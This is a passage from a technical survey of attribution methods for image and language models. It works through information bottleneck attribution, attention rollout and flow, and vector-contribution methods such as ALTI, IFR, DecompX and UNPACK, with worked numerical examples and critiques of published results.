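Because the information term is a sum over the feature map, it is usually thousands of times larger than the classification loss. Schulz and colleagues therefore express $\beta$ relative to $k$, the number of activations in the map, and prefer $\beta = 10/k$. At $1000/k$ the optimiser discards everything and the heatmap is uniform. Raising $\beta$ from $1/k$ to $10/k$ keeps ResNet-50 almost perfectly accurate but reduces the average information term per activation from 0.248 to 0.098.

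So the number of bits depends on $\beta$, which the user chooses. Schulz and colleagues present bits as an absolute scale for comparing models, images and regions. This works for regions of one heatmap, but there is no obvious way to choose equivalent values of $\beta$ for two models with different layers and different sensitivity to noise.

It is also hard to tell from a heatmap whether $\beta$ is right. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), which introduced a bottleneck for image–text models, reports that very small and very large values of $\beta$ rank regions similarly, even though nearly all the information passes through the bottleneck at small values and almost none at large ones.

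The choice of layer affects the ranking itself. On film reviews, Jiang and colleagues got their best results from layers 1, 8 and 9 of BERT, and worse results from the layers in between. Hong and colleagues made IBA maps from different layers of a vision transformer, and the maps differed more the further apart the layers were. For one picture, an early layer's map highlighted a barrel, while later layers' maps highlighted the top or the bottom of the wheels. No layer was consistently the best when they used a faithfulness test to choose one for each image.

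The CoIBA method inserts a bottleneck at many layers and uses the same $\lambda$ in all of them. Each patch has one $\lambda$ for all its channels, because a channel in layer 5 has no particular relation to the channel with the same number in layer 8. A patch can then score zero only if the network can do without it at every chosen layer. CoIBA takes 0.062 seconds per image, compared with 0.060 for IBA.

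The shared mask makes the maps more specific to the chosen class. On FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset with known bird parts, CoIBA scored 98.2 out of 100 for distinguishing the parts that indicate different classes, compared with 71.7 for IBA. IBA did slightly better on all four checks of whether the map includes everything important. CoIBA users still have to choose a first and last layer, but the choice of layers is less critical than it is with IBA.

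### Redundant evidence

The earlier model with two switches outputs 1 if either is on. When both are on, the optimiser can replace one with noise, which lowers the bit count without changing the output. That switch then scores zero and the other gets all the attribution. The guarantee is correct, since the model can do without the first switch, but the choice between them may be arbitrary. Occlusion fails differently, because it gives both switches zero. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that IBA may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class.

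This matters in medicine, where a doctor needs to see every sign of disease. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*, describe IBA as a preservation game, which keeps just enough for the prediction. Their Inverse IBA plays a deletion game, looking for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. It swaps signal and noise in the classification term,

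$$Z_{\mathrm{inv}} = \lambda \epsilon + (1-\lambda)R,$$

and rewards a wrong answer instead of a right one. Now noise on one switch achieves nothing, and the optimiser has to mark both.

On one chest X-ray, IBA highlighted two areas with the highest severity score, while Inverse IBA found all such areas and also a mildly affected one. Removing the regions marked by Inverse IBA also changed the output more than removing those marked by IBA, which is the effect Inverse IBA optimises for. Inverse IBA overlapped more than IBA with doctors' markings for a detector of severe COVID-19 damage (0.243 against 0.222), but less on a set of eight other conditions (0.088 against 0.114). Such overlap is better evidence that an attribution is plausible than that it is faithful to the model.

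### Grid patterns and variation between runs

Some layers skip positions in the map below them. The optimiser can add noise at these positions without affecting the layer's output, which leaves a grid pattern in the mask. Schulz and colleagues prevent this by blurring $\lambda$ with a Gaussian filter during the optimisation. Blurring only the finished heatmap would hide the grid, but the optimiser could still add noise at the skipped positions. The drawback of blurring $\lambda$ is that a small important detail has to share its $\lambda$ with its surroundings.

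The noise also makes heatmaps differ between runs. Schulz and colleagues describe the variation as slight, while Zhu and colleagues argue that the optimiser can get stuck in many different local solutions.

Zhu and colleagues propose the Narrowing Information Bottleneck, which removes the noise, the optimisation and $\beta$. They multiply all activations $z$ in a layer by a single number $\lambda$, raise it from 0 to 1, and credit each location with its part of the change in the target $f$:

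$$A_i = \sum_c z_{ic}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\lambda z)}{\partial(\lambda z_{ic})}\,d\lambda.$$

The scores can be negative, satisfy completeness and don't change between runs. But the method is integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer with a zero baseline. Removing the noise also removes the link to information, because the mutual information in the paper's theorem grows without limit as the noise shrinks to zero.

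The method did well in the paper's tests with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Increasing the number of steps from 5 to 20 should make the integral more accurate, but it made one of the two scores for text explanations clearly worse on all three datasets. Either the more accurate attributions are less faithful or that score is a poor measure of faithfulness.

### Captions that don't match the picture

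With CLIP, the bottleneck uses the text as the target when it explains the image. Even if the caption is unrelated to the image, optimising for the match still produces a heatmap. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call this a forced explanation and argue that it comes from treating every pair as equally reliable. They train an extra network to predict a variance for each sample. A high variance weakens the pressure to fit the target and adds stronger noise, which leaves the heatmap for a mismatched pair nearly blank.

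A blank map makes sense if CLIP gives the pair a low score. But if CLIP wrongly gives it a high score, a user would want to know which part of the picture caused the mistake, and the extra network could suppress that evidence.

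## Attention rollout and attention flow

Attention rollout and attention flow score input tokens using only the attention weights from an ordinary forward pass. They require no gradients, added noise or changes to the input. Abnar and Zuidema designed both methods because, in a transformer with more than one layer, an attention weight in an upper layer doesn't refer to a single input token.

### What an upper-layer weight refers to

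An attention weight on the second position is a weight on the second token only in the first layer. In later layers, the weight applies to a mixture of information from different tokens, because attention in earlier layers has already moved content between positions.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how mixed these vectors are in BERT. For each position, they computed the gradient of its vector with respect to every input token, then divided the size of the gradient for the position's own token by the total for all tokens. The median share was 30.6% after the first of 12 layers, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, the original token was still the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions, and a trained linear map could identify it from the final vector 93% of the time. But attention to a position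 can't be treated as attention to its original word when that word supplies only about a tenth of what the position holds.

Abnar and Zuidema found a related problem in a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Above the third layer, its attention weights were nearly uniform, so they gave little indication of which word had determined the answer.

### Rollout multiplies the weights

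Let $W$ be one layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, in which row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, Abnar and Zuidema approximate the layer as $V + WV = (W+I)V$, where $V$ holds the vectors entering the layer and $I$ is the identity matrix. They then rescale each row to sum to one:

$$A = 0.5W + 0.5I.$$

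Rollout multiplies these matrices across the layers, $A_L \cdots A_2A_1$. The attributions are the row of this product for the position that makes the prediction. Each score is the sum of the values of all paths from that position to one input token, where the value of a path is the product of its weights.

Take two tokens and two layers, with

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

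Two paths connect the first node in the top layer to the first token. Their values are $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, which add up to a score of 0.76 for that token. The second token's score is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The node's raw attention weights, before the residual adjustment, are 0.6 and 0.4.

This product has an exact meaning in a network with a single attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write out such a network's output at each position as a weighted sum of the transformed input vectors, where the weights are the rollout scores. Even in this network, the scores ignore the lengths of the transformed vectors.

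### Flow treats the weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same attention matrices as rollout but treats each weight as the capacity of an edge in a network. A token's score is the maximum flow between the top node and that token, given that no edge can exceed its capacity and that as much must leave each intermediate node as enters it. The smallest weight on a path therefore limits the flow along that path.

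In the example, the two paths to the first token can carry $\min(0.8, 0.9) = 0.8$ and $\min(0.2, 0.2) = 0.2$, so its score is 1.0. The paths to the second token can carry 0.1 and 0.2, so its score is 0.3. We can add the capacities here because the paths share no pipes. In deeper networks the paths overlap, so computing the score takes a maximum-flow algorithm.

The flow scores sum to 1.3, although only 1 unit can leave the top node, because each score assumes that the other token receives nothing. Flow scores are also less sensitive than rollout scores to changes in the weights. If the first row of $A_1$ changes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, the first token's rollout score drops from 0.76 to 0.68, but its flow stays at 1.0 because the edge above can carry at most 0.8. Abnar and Zuidema accordingly found that rollout gives more focused maps, while flow spreads its scores over a set of tokens.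 In their tests, both methods agreed with gradients and blank-out better than raw attention did.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" gives the time complexity as $O(dn^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow, with $d$ layers and $n$ tokens. The rollout figure is for computing one row of the product of attention matrices, which is enough to explain one prediction. For 12 layers and 100 tokens, the formulas give about 120,000 steps for rollout and 14 billion for flow, ignoring constant factors. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the steps by 4 for rollout and 16 for flow.

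Attention flow is feasible to compute for short inputs, although Deiseroth and colleagues dismiss it as unfeasible. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) needed 1.4 to 2.1 seconds per prediction for a one-sentence GPT-2 prompt on a personal computer. Newer algorithms take time almost proportional to the number of edges, about $dn^2$, but long inputs still require a lot of computation.

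### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, defend attention flow on theoretical grounds. They treat the input tokens as players in a game whose payoff is the total flow through the participating tokens. They compute the maximum flow once, for the whole graph, and argue that blocking one token doesn't affect the flow through the others, because tokens in the same layer have no edges between them. Each token would then always add its own flow to the total, and that flow would be its Shapley value. They recommend attention flow because Shapley values are equal for interchangeable players and zero for players that contribute nothing.

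Metzger and colleagues found an error in the proof. Tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity in higher layers. Suppose a node in the next layer gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, and the only edge from that node to the prediction has capacity 0.5. Either token can send 0.5 alone, but the two together can still send only 0.5. A token therefore adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.25.

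A single maximum flow for the whole graph doesn't have to give 0.25 to each, because any split that adds up to 0.5, such as 0.5 and 0 or 0.1 and 0.4, is a maximum flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) raise this objection in *Generalized Attention Flow*. For every sentence they tried, a standard solver returned the same total but different attributions when they built the flow problem in two equivalent ways. Shapley values are unique for a given game, so these attributions can't be Shapley values.

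The earlier two-token example is ambiguous in the same way. If we send flow to both tokens at once, the maximum total is 1, and the second token's share can be anything from 0 to 0.3. Rollout's split of 0.76 and 0.24 is one of these maximum flows.

Metzger and colleagues avoid the problem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and defining a group's payoff as the sum of these flows. They call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial. In the example with the shared pipe, each token would get 0.5, although the network can carry only 0.5 in total.

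Azarkhalili and Libbrecht instead keep one joint flow and make it unique with a log barrier. They minimise

$$-F - \mu\sum_e\big[\log f_e + \log(u_e - f_e)\big],$$

where $F$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow on edge $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. The sum penalises edges that are nearly empty or nearly full, and it leaves exactly one best solution. With the shared pipe, both tokens get about 0.25.

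They then prove that the unique flows are Shapley values, but the payoff in their theorem is

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the flow through token $i$ in the solution for the whole graph. The flows stay fixed whichever tokens take part, so each token always adds exactly $f_i$, and the result follows at once. By this argument any list of numbers consists of Shapley values, for the game that adds them up. That includes rollout scores, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claimed could not be Shapley values for any game.

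The barrier solution also differs from the Shapley values of a game in which the flow is recomputed for each group of tokens. If the second token's own pipe has a capacity of 0.1 instead of 0.5, its Shapley value in that game is 0.05, but its flow is about 0.065 with barriers on the three pipes and $\mu$ close to zero.

Even a correct theorem of this kind would concern the flow, not the model's output. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but they say it reflects the model's confidence. Total flow doesn't reflect confidence in a classifier that reads its answer from one top position, because the attention weights in each row sum to one. The total flow from that position is therefore always 1, whether the model assigns its answer a probability of 51% or 99%.

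### What attention weights leave out

Neither method accounts for the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, tokens with low attention weights can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high ones. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured attention using the lengths of the transformed vectors as well as the weights. They found that BERT attends little to special tokens, such as the separator between sentences, although earlier studies of attention weights had suggested the opposite.

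A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a model can get around this by putting most of the weight on a token with a tiny value vector, so that the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Rollout and flow would both treat that weight as a strong connection.

The weights themselves can also be partly arbitrary. Brunner and colleagues prove that when an input has sufficiently more tokens than the head has dimensions (64 in BERT), different attention weights can generally produce the same output. For example, suppose a head has one dimension and three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Later layers receive the same input in both cases, but rollout scores the tokens differently.

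Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. Abnar and Zuidema suggest building their graph from effective attention, but its weights can be negative, and an edge in a flow network can't have a negative capacity.

The graph also omits feed-forward layers. They process each position separately, so including them would add no connections between tokens, but they can amplify or erase information that attention has moved to a position.

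### The fixed half weight

The formula $0.5W + 0.5I$ weights attention and the residual connection equally in every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this weighting by splitting each attention block's output into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all other positions' vectors. On average, the other positions supplied 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base, compared with about 48% under rollout's formula. Their share ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base, so no single constant would be right everywhere.

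These figures seem hard to reconcile with Brunner and colleagues' finding that, after one layer, a token contributes only 30.6% of the representation at its own position. The results may differ partly because Brunner and colleagues add up the sizes of the individual contributions, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues first add the contributions as vectors, which can partly cancel. Brunner and colleagues' gradients also pass through the feed-forward layer.

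Weighting attention and the residual connection equally can change the scores considerably. In the two-token example, the second token's rollout score falls from 0.24 to 0.11 if attention has a weight of 0.2 and the residual connection 0.8. The error grows with depth. If a position keeps 51% of its content at each layer, only 0.03% has never moved after 12 layers, compared with 8% if it keeps 81%.

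### One map for every target

Neither calculation depends on which output is being explained, so a sentiment classifier's map is the same for "positive" as for "negative", and a language model's map is the same for every possible next token. Deiseroth and colleagues cite this as one reason rollout tends to highlight irrelevant tokens.

Metzger and colleagues give an example from a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, which assigned "John is a good killer." an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji cut that to 10% and raised the probability of "positive" from below 1% to 59%. Attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji a low score, even though the emoji had changed the answer. When they computed flow for each head separately, all of the flow in some heads went to the emoji. Averaging across heads had hidden this, and attention weights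 can't show which heads matter for the answer.

### Early tokens in decoders

Most current language models are decoders, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Multiplying the attention matrices favours the first token, because every position can attend to it and later positions also receive its content through the tokens in between. Suppose there are three tokens and each position divides its attention equally among the positions it can attend to. After one layer without residual connections, the last position gives each token a third of its attention. After 12 layers with attention weighted 0.5, the last position's rollout scores for the three tokens, in order, are 94%, 5% and 1%. With a weight of 0.2, they are 61%, 21% and 18%.

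Wu and colleagues prove that without residual connections, and under mild conditions on the weights, the rollout score concentrates entirely on the first token as the number of layers grows. Limiting attention to a fixed number of recent tokens slows this down but doesn't prevent it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to networks with residual connections. The score still concentrates entirely on the first token if the weights given to attention sum to infinity over the layers, as they do when the weight is the same in every layer. If the weights shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite, later tokens keep part of the score.

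Herasimchyk and colleagues also estimated a separate attention weight for each layer from the forward pass. They compared the resulting scores by position with the influence measured using gradients and blank-out, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the scores and the measured influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for rollout without residual connections, and the improvement over the fixed half weight was similar. This doesn't isolate the effect of the residual weights, because for some models the researchers also included the value vectors. The scores are also averages over many texts, so they describe a model's general preference for certain positions and don't explain individual predictions.

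Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can reach before using either method on a decoder. Metzger and colleagues attempt this for flow by requiring that all tokens score the same when all attention weights are equal. However, the divisor they print for token $m$ when predicting position $n$ of $N$ is $1+(N-(n-m))-m$, which simplifies to $1+N-n$. This is the same for every token, so dividing by it can't change how the tokens rank. In their GPT-2 results, the first token received the most flow regardless of the text.

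### Gradients as capacities

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's method has a version, AGF, that changes the capacities as well as the solver. It uses

$$\text{mean over heads of } \max\!\left(0,\; W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial W_{ij}}\right),$$

where $y$ is the target. This is input times gradient applied to an attention weight, with negative results set to zero. A second version, GF, uses the positive part of the gradient alone.

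AGF's capacities depend on the target, so different classes can have different maps. But a connection that lowers the target gets a capacity of zero, so the map can't show evidence against an answer. The capacities also depend on the value vectors. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W_{ij}$ is the dot product of token $j$'s value vector and the target's sensitivity to the head's output, so a tiny value vector usually means a tiny capacity. The gradient also passes through later feed-forward layers, but it measures only their local slopes.

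AGF handles the residual connection worse, because it drops the half weight without replacing it. Content can stay at its position only if that position attends to itself, whereas the residual stream in the real model carries it forward regardless. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested only encoders, where the bias toward early tokens doesn't arise from masking. In a decoder, smaller capacities for tokens with tiny value vectors might reduce this bias, but the first token would still have the most paths.

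These repairs make AGF part flow method and part gradient method, so its results are weak evidence that attention weights are a good source of attributions. The same solver with plain attention weights as capacities did worse than AGF in removal tests on all five of the paper's datasets. AGF also needs a backward pass and can suffer from the same saturated and shattered gradients as other gradient methods.

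## Information Flow Routes and other vector-contribution methods

Rollout and attention flow leave out the vectors that attention weights multiply, but an ordinary forward pass computes those vectors anyway. For head $h$, let $\alpha^h_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and let $f^h(x_j)$ be the result of applying the head's value and output matrices to $x_j$. After attention, the vector at position $i$ is

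$$y_i = x_i + \sum_j\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j).$$

The residual connection supplies $x_i$, and each source token supplies one vector per head. Because the residual connection's contribution is one of the vectors in the sum, rollout's fixed half weight is unnecessary. Transformers also normalise their vectors by dividing by a measure of their size. If we treat that divisor as a constant for a given input, normalisation scales every part equally, and the parts still add up to the normalised vector, apart from constant biases.

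We still need a rule for turning these vectors into scores. Kobayashi and colleagues used each vector's length, but this gives high scores to two long vectors that point in opposite directions, even though they cancel each other out.

### Scoring a vector by its distance from the sum

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduce ALTI, which scores a vector by how close it lies to the sum it is part of. If $y$ is the sum and $z$ is one part, then

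$$\mathrm{proximity}(z,y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z-y\|_1,\; 0\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Dividing each proximity by the total over all parts gives shares that sum to one.

Suppose the parts are (3, 0) and (1, 1), so the sum is (4, 1), with $\|y\|_1 = 5$. The distances to the sum are 2 and 3, the proximities are 3 and 2, and the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Each proximity equals the part's own $\ell_1$ length, which always happens when no two parts have opposite signs in the same coordinate.

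The rule can fail when parts cancel. If the parts are (3, 0) and (−2, 1), their sum is $y = (1, 1)$, with $\|y\|_1 = 2$. Both parts are at distance 3 from the sum, which is more than 2, so both proximities are clipped to 0 and the shares are undefined. This should rarely happen in a real model, because the residual vector usually lies close to the sum, but individual parts are very often clipped to 0.

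Ferrando and colleagues use absolute values instead of squares because a few coordinates in these models are very large and would dominate a sum of squares. In their removal tests, this choice mattered much less than switching from lengths to proximities.

ALTI adds up a token's vectors over all heads and scores the sum, then multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does. It ignores the feed-forward layers and the final classifier, so it can't explain each output class separately, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge.

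### Tracing routes back from the output

Information Flow Routes (IFR) uses the same proximity rule to find the part of the network that mattered for one prediction. Ferrando and Voita build a graph with two nodes per position in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block. The algorithm works from the top down:

1. It starts at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction.
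2. It computes the share of every vector that was added to form this one, whether from an attention head, the feed-forward block or the residual connection.
3. It keeps the edges whose share exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and moves to the nodes they come from.
4. It repeats the last two steps at each new node until it reaches the input.

IFR is fast because it takes one forward pass and some arithmetic. It took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 prompts, which Ferrando and Voita compare with a published time of 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on activation patching. The two searches differ, though, because IFR never tests the effect of removing an edge.

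IFR applies the threshold $\tau$ to each node separately, which can distort the graph. Ferrando and Voita use values between 0.01 and 0.04. At 0.04, IFR drops thirty tokens that each supply 3% of a vector, even though together they supply 90%. It also keeps a chain of ten edges with shares of 5% each, whose product is only about $10^{-13}$. Passing credit back through the whole graph in proportion to the shares avoids the threshold and gives every input token a score.

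IFR also scores each head separately, unlike ALTI. Suppose the residual vector is (2, 2), and one token sends (2, 0) through one head and (−2, 0) through another. The token's net contribution is zero, so ALTI gives it no credit. IFR gives the two heads shares of 1/3 and 0, so the token gets a third of the credit. This finer division also affects comparisons between components. Ferrando and Voita note that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than attention heads, which they expect because IFR splits attention into many pieces but leaves each feed-forward block whole.

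The routes can still reveal unexpected behaviour. In Llama 2, most layers added almost nothing to the vector of the first full stop in a text, and later positions used that vector much as they used the marker at the start of the text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation such as "St.".

Tracing an answer back to the prompt is also harder when a model writes out its reasoning. If the model calculates a total and repeats it in its answer, the trace may assign most of the credit to the total already written and little to the prompt. *Tracing the Evidence* describes a newer method, FlashTrace, which traces the credit assigned to such intermediate tokens back for a limited number of further steps.

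### Value Zeroing

We can also score a vector by removing it and measuring what changes, rather than by its geometry. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) does this within one layer at a time, using a method called Value Zeroing. The method sets token $j$'s value vector to zero in every head and runs the rest of the layer. Token $j$'s score for position $i$ is the cosine distance between the old and new outputs at that position.

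The token keeps its query and key, so the attention weights don't change. If we removed the token's whole vector from the layer's input, its key would change as well, which would shift the attention weights at other positions. The result would then mix the loss of the token's content with the effect of the change in attention.

Unlike ALTI, Value Zeroing includes the feed-forward block, which can amplify or cancel attention's output. Like occlusion, though, it can give tokens low scores when they provide the same evidence as each other. It needs one extra run of each layer for every token, so scoring a text of 100 tokens takes about 100 forward passes.

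Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", only "pictures" shows that the verb should be "do" instead of "does". When they hid the verb, BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, so it must usually have used the deciding word. Value Zeroing gave that word more weight than the other single-layer methods did, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. This is better evidence than most human annotation because no other word in the sentence indicates the answer, but it doesn't show in which layer BERT used the word.

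Value Zeroing uses rollout to extend its single-layer scores to the whole network. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) object in *DecompX* that rollout reduces each vector to a single number and so loses its direction. Suppose token A contributes (1, 0) to an intermediate vector and token B contributes (0, 1), and the next layer reads only the first coordinate. Everything that layer passes on came from A, but rollout still assigns each token a share of one half.

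### Carrying the vectors forward

DecompX keeps the vectors. It writes each position's vector as a sum with one part per input token,

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k},$$

and sends every part through the network separately. At the start, each position consists entirely of its own token. Attention then mixes the parts using the weights from the ordinary forward pass, and normalisation divides each part by the same constant.

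Feed-forward layers are harder to decompose because applying a nonlinear function to a sum isn't the same as applying it to each part and adding the results. DecompX treats each neuron as LRP does, multiplying each part of the neuron's input $z$ by the ratio $\phi(z)/z$. If tokens A and B contribute 3 and −1 to a ReLU neuron's input, the output is 2, and DecompX attributes 3 to A and −1 to B.

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to language models that generate text. It divides each neuron's output among the tokens using a softmax over their contributions. In the same example, A gets 1.96 and B gets 0.04, so B receives a little positive credit for a neuron that it partly suppressed. The softmax also gives credit to tokens that contributed nothing. If one token contributes 2 to a neuron and 99 others contribute 0, the first token gets only 7% of the neuron's output.

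Both methods carry the parts to the output, where the final matrix turns each part into a signed contribution to any class or token. In one of Modarressi and colleagues' examples, a model judged that one sentence follows from another. ALTI gave weight to the words "or bolted", but DecompX showed that these words mattered instead for the answer that the sentences contradict each other.

The contributions add up to the target's whole score, not to its difference from a baseline, so they include the network's biases, which no token caused. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between each token's part and the bias. If two tokens have dot products of 3 and −1, they get three quarters and one quarter of the bias. The scores then sum correctly, but some of a token's credit may come from a term that is the same for every input.

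Since the parts remain vectors, we can also ask which tokens moved an internal vector in a particular direction. Hong and colleagues trained a probe to detect untruthful answers from a model's activations, then used DePass to find the tokens that pushed the activations in the untruthful direction. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model completed 57.5% of factual statements correctly, but only 10.2% when given misinformation. Masking the tokens that DePass selected raised this to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that scores tokens by their own activations. DePass did better in 10 of 12 such comparisons across models and datasets, with the exceptions being two Qwen2 models on multiple-choice questions.

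Storing the vectors takes a lot of memory. With 1,000 tokens, each position has up to 1,000 parts. If each part has 4,096 coordinates, every layer can require about four billion numbers.

### What the proximity rule misses

ALTI and IFR can't show evidence against a prediction. If the parts of a sum are (5, 5) and (−1, −1), their proximities are 6 and 0. The second part reduced the sum but gets the same score as a part that added nothing.

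The shares also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. If we rotate the parts (3, 0) and (1, 1) by 45 degrees, their lengths and the angle between them stay the same, but their shares change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.75 and 0.25. In a model such as Llama 2, we could rotate every vector in the residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any outputs. IFR would still give different scores, so it violates implementation invariance. Using Euclidean distance would fix this problem, with shares of 0.71 and 0.29 in both cases, but nothing about the model requires that distance either.

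A more serious limitation is that IFR starts from the final vector, not from a particular output. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) demonstrate the consequences in *Every Component Is a Lookup* with 100 pairs of prompts for GPT-2 small. One prompt in each pair repeats a name, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", and the model should answer "Alice". The control prompt replaces the second "Bob" with a third name. GPT-2 has attention heads that copy names from the prompt to the output, so the third name should get much more credit when it is the target than when another name is.

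The table shows the score of the token at the position of the second "Bob", as a percentage of all positive credit in the prompt. Three of the methods explain the difference between the target name's logit and a rival name's logit.

| Method | Control prompt, target is the token's own name | Control prompt, target is another name | Repeated name, target is that name |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
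| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 |
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |

IFR gives the token 7.2% whichever name is the target, because the same vectors formed the final vector in both cases. The arithmetic is correct, but the score doesn't show why the model favoured one name over another. AttnLRP gives the token more than half of the positive credit for its own name and a negative score for the other name.

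The last column concerns suppression. When a name repeats, some of GPT-2's heads detect the repetition and steer the copying heads away from it. Chen and colleagues measure how much of the copying signal disappears by dividing the drop from the first column to the third by the drop from the first to the second. The ratio is 0.89 for AttnLRP, 0.67 for CP-LRP and 1.09 for their own method, UNPACK. They point out that nobody knows the correct value, so a higher ratio doesn't make a method better. They also take IFR's lower score for the repeated name as a sign of suppression, but IFR would give the same 4.8% for any target, so the score can't reflect suppression specific to that name.

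CP-LRP's result may be lower because it holds the attention weights fixed, as ALTI, IFR, DecompX and DePass also do. The suppression works by changing what the copying heads attend to, and a method with fixed weights can't credit a token for that change. Suppose token C makes a head attend to A instead of B, A's value adds 4 to the target, and B's would add nothing. With fixed weights, A gets 4 and C gets 0, although removing C would lower the output by 4.

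### UNPACK: sending credit back from the target

UNPACK starts with the row of the final matrix that produces the target's logit and subtracts either the average row over the whole vocabulary or the row for another token. This removes any offset shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the model's probabilities. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so scores that summed to the raw logit would mostly reflect that offset.

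Each component's initial credit is the dot product of its output with this target direction, and it can be negative. UNPACK divides an attention head's credit among the source positions it read from, and a feed-forward layer's credit among its neurons. It then passes these amounts to the earlier components that supplied the inputs. A head's credit is split equally among its values, keys and queries, so a token can also get credit for directing attention. This equal split is a convention, and even a head whose attention pattern could hardly have changed sends two thirds of its credit through its keys and queries.

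UNPACK stops using the target after the first step and instead divides a component's credit among its parts by how well each part aligns with the component's own output. Suppose a head wrote (10, 1), where token A supplied (10, 0) and token B supplied (0, 1), and the head got its credit because a later component read the second coordinate. B supplied everything the later component read, but A gets 99% of the credit. UNPACK is close to IFR in this respect, but it uses a signed projection onto the sum where IFR uses a clipped distance.

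Taking the vectors into account does help with tokens that attract attention but contribute little. When Chen and colleagues divided credit by attention weights and neuron activations alone, the start-of-text token scored highest in 32% of the repeated-name prompts they tested, compared with none when they used UNPACK's alignment rule.

Cancellation needs special treatment here too. If two parts contribute 3 and −2, dividing by their sum gives shares of 3 and −2, and repeating this over many layers can inflate the scores without limit. UNPACK therefore keeps the divisor at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 4 here. The shares become 0.75 and −0.5, which add up to only a quarter of the credit being divided. In a small removal test, the token scores did about as well as chance without such a floor, while multipliers from 0.2 to 2 all worked. Because this step loses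 credit, the final scores can't be read as a complete division of the logit.

Even with a target, UNPACK measures contribution, not causal effect. Chen and colleagues found that first-layer components got high credit whether or not the prompt repeated a name, and they compared these components to a bias term. They could identify this pattern only because they had matching control prompts.

### Layer-wise Target Propagation and the return to gradients

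*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP; Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) propagates the target vector backwards. LTP starts with the target's row of the final matrix and computes, layer by layer, the direction at each earlier position that would have raised the target's logit. At the input, this gives a vector $t_i$ for every token, and the token's score is the dot product of $t_i$ and the token's embedding.

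They describe each backward step as an inverse transformation, but their derivations take gradients. If a layer halves a vector, its inverse would double the target, but LTP halves it, which is correct for attribution. Suppose an embedding is 3, two layers multiply it by 2 and then by 0.5, and the target reads the result with a weight of 4. The forward pass turns 3 into 6 and then back into 3, which contributes 12. The backward pass turns the weight of 4 into 2 and then back into 4, and multiplying that by the embedding also gives 12.

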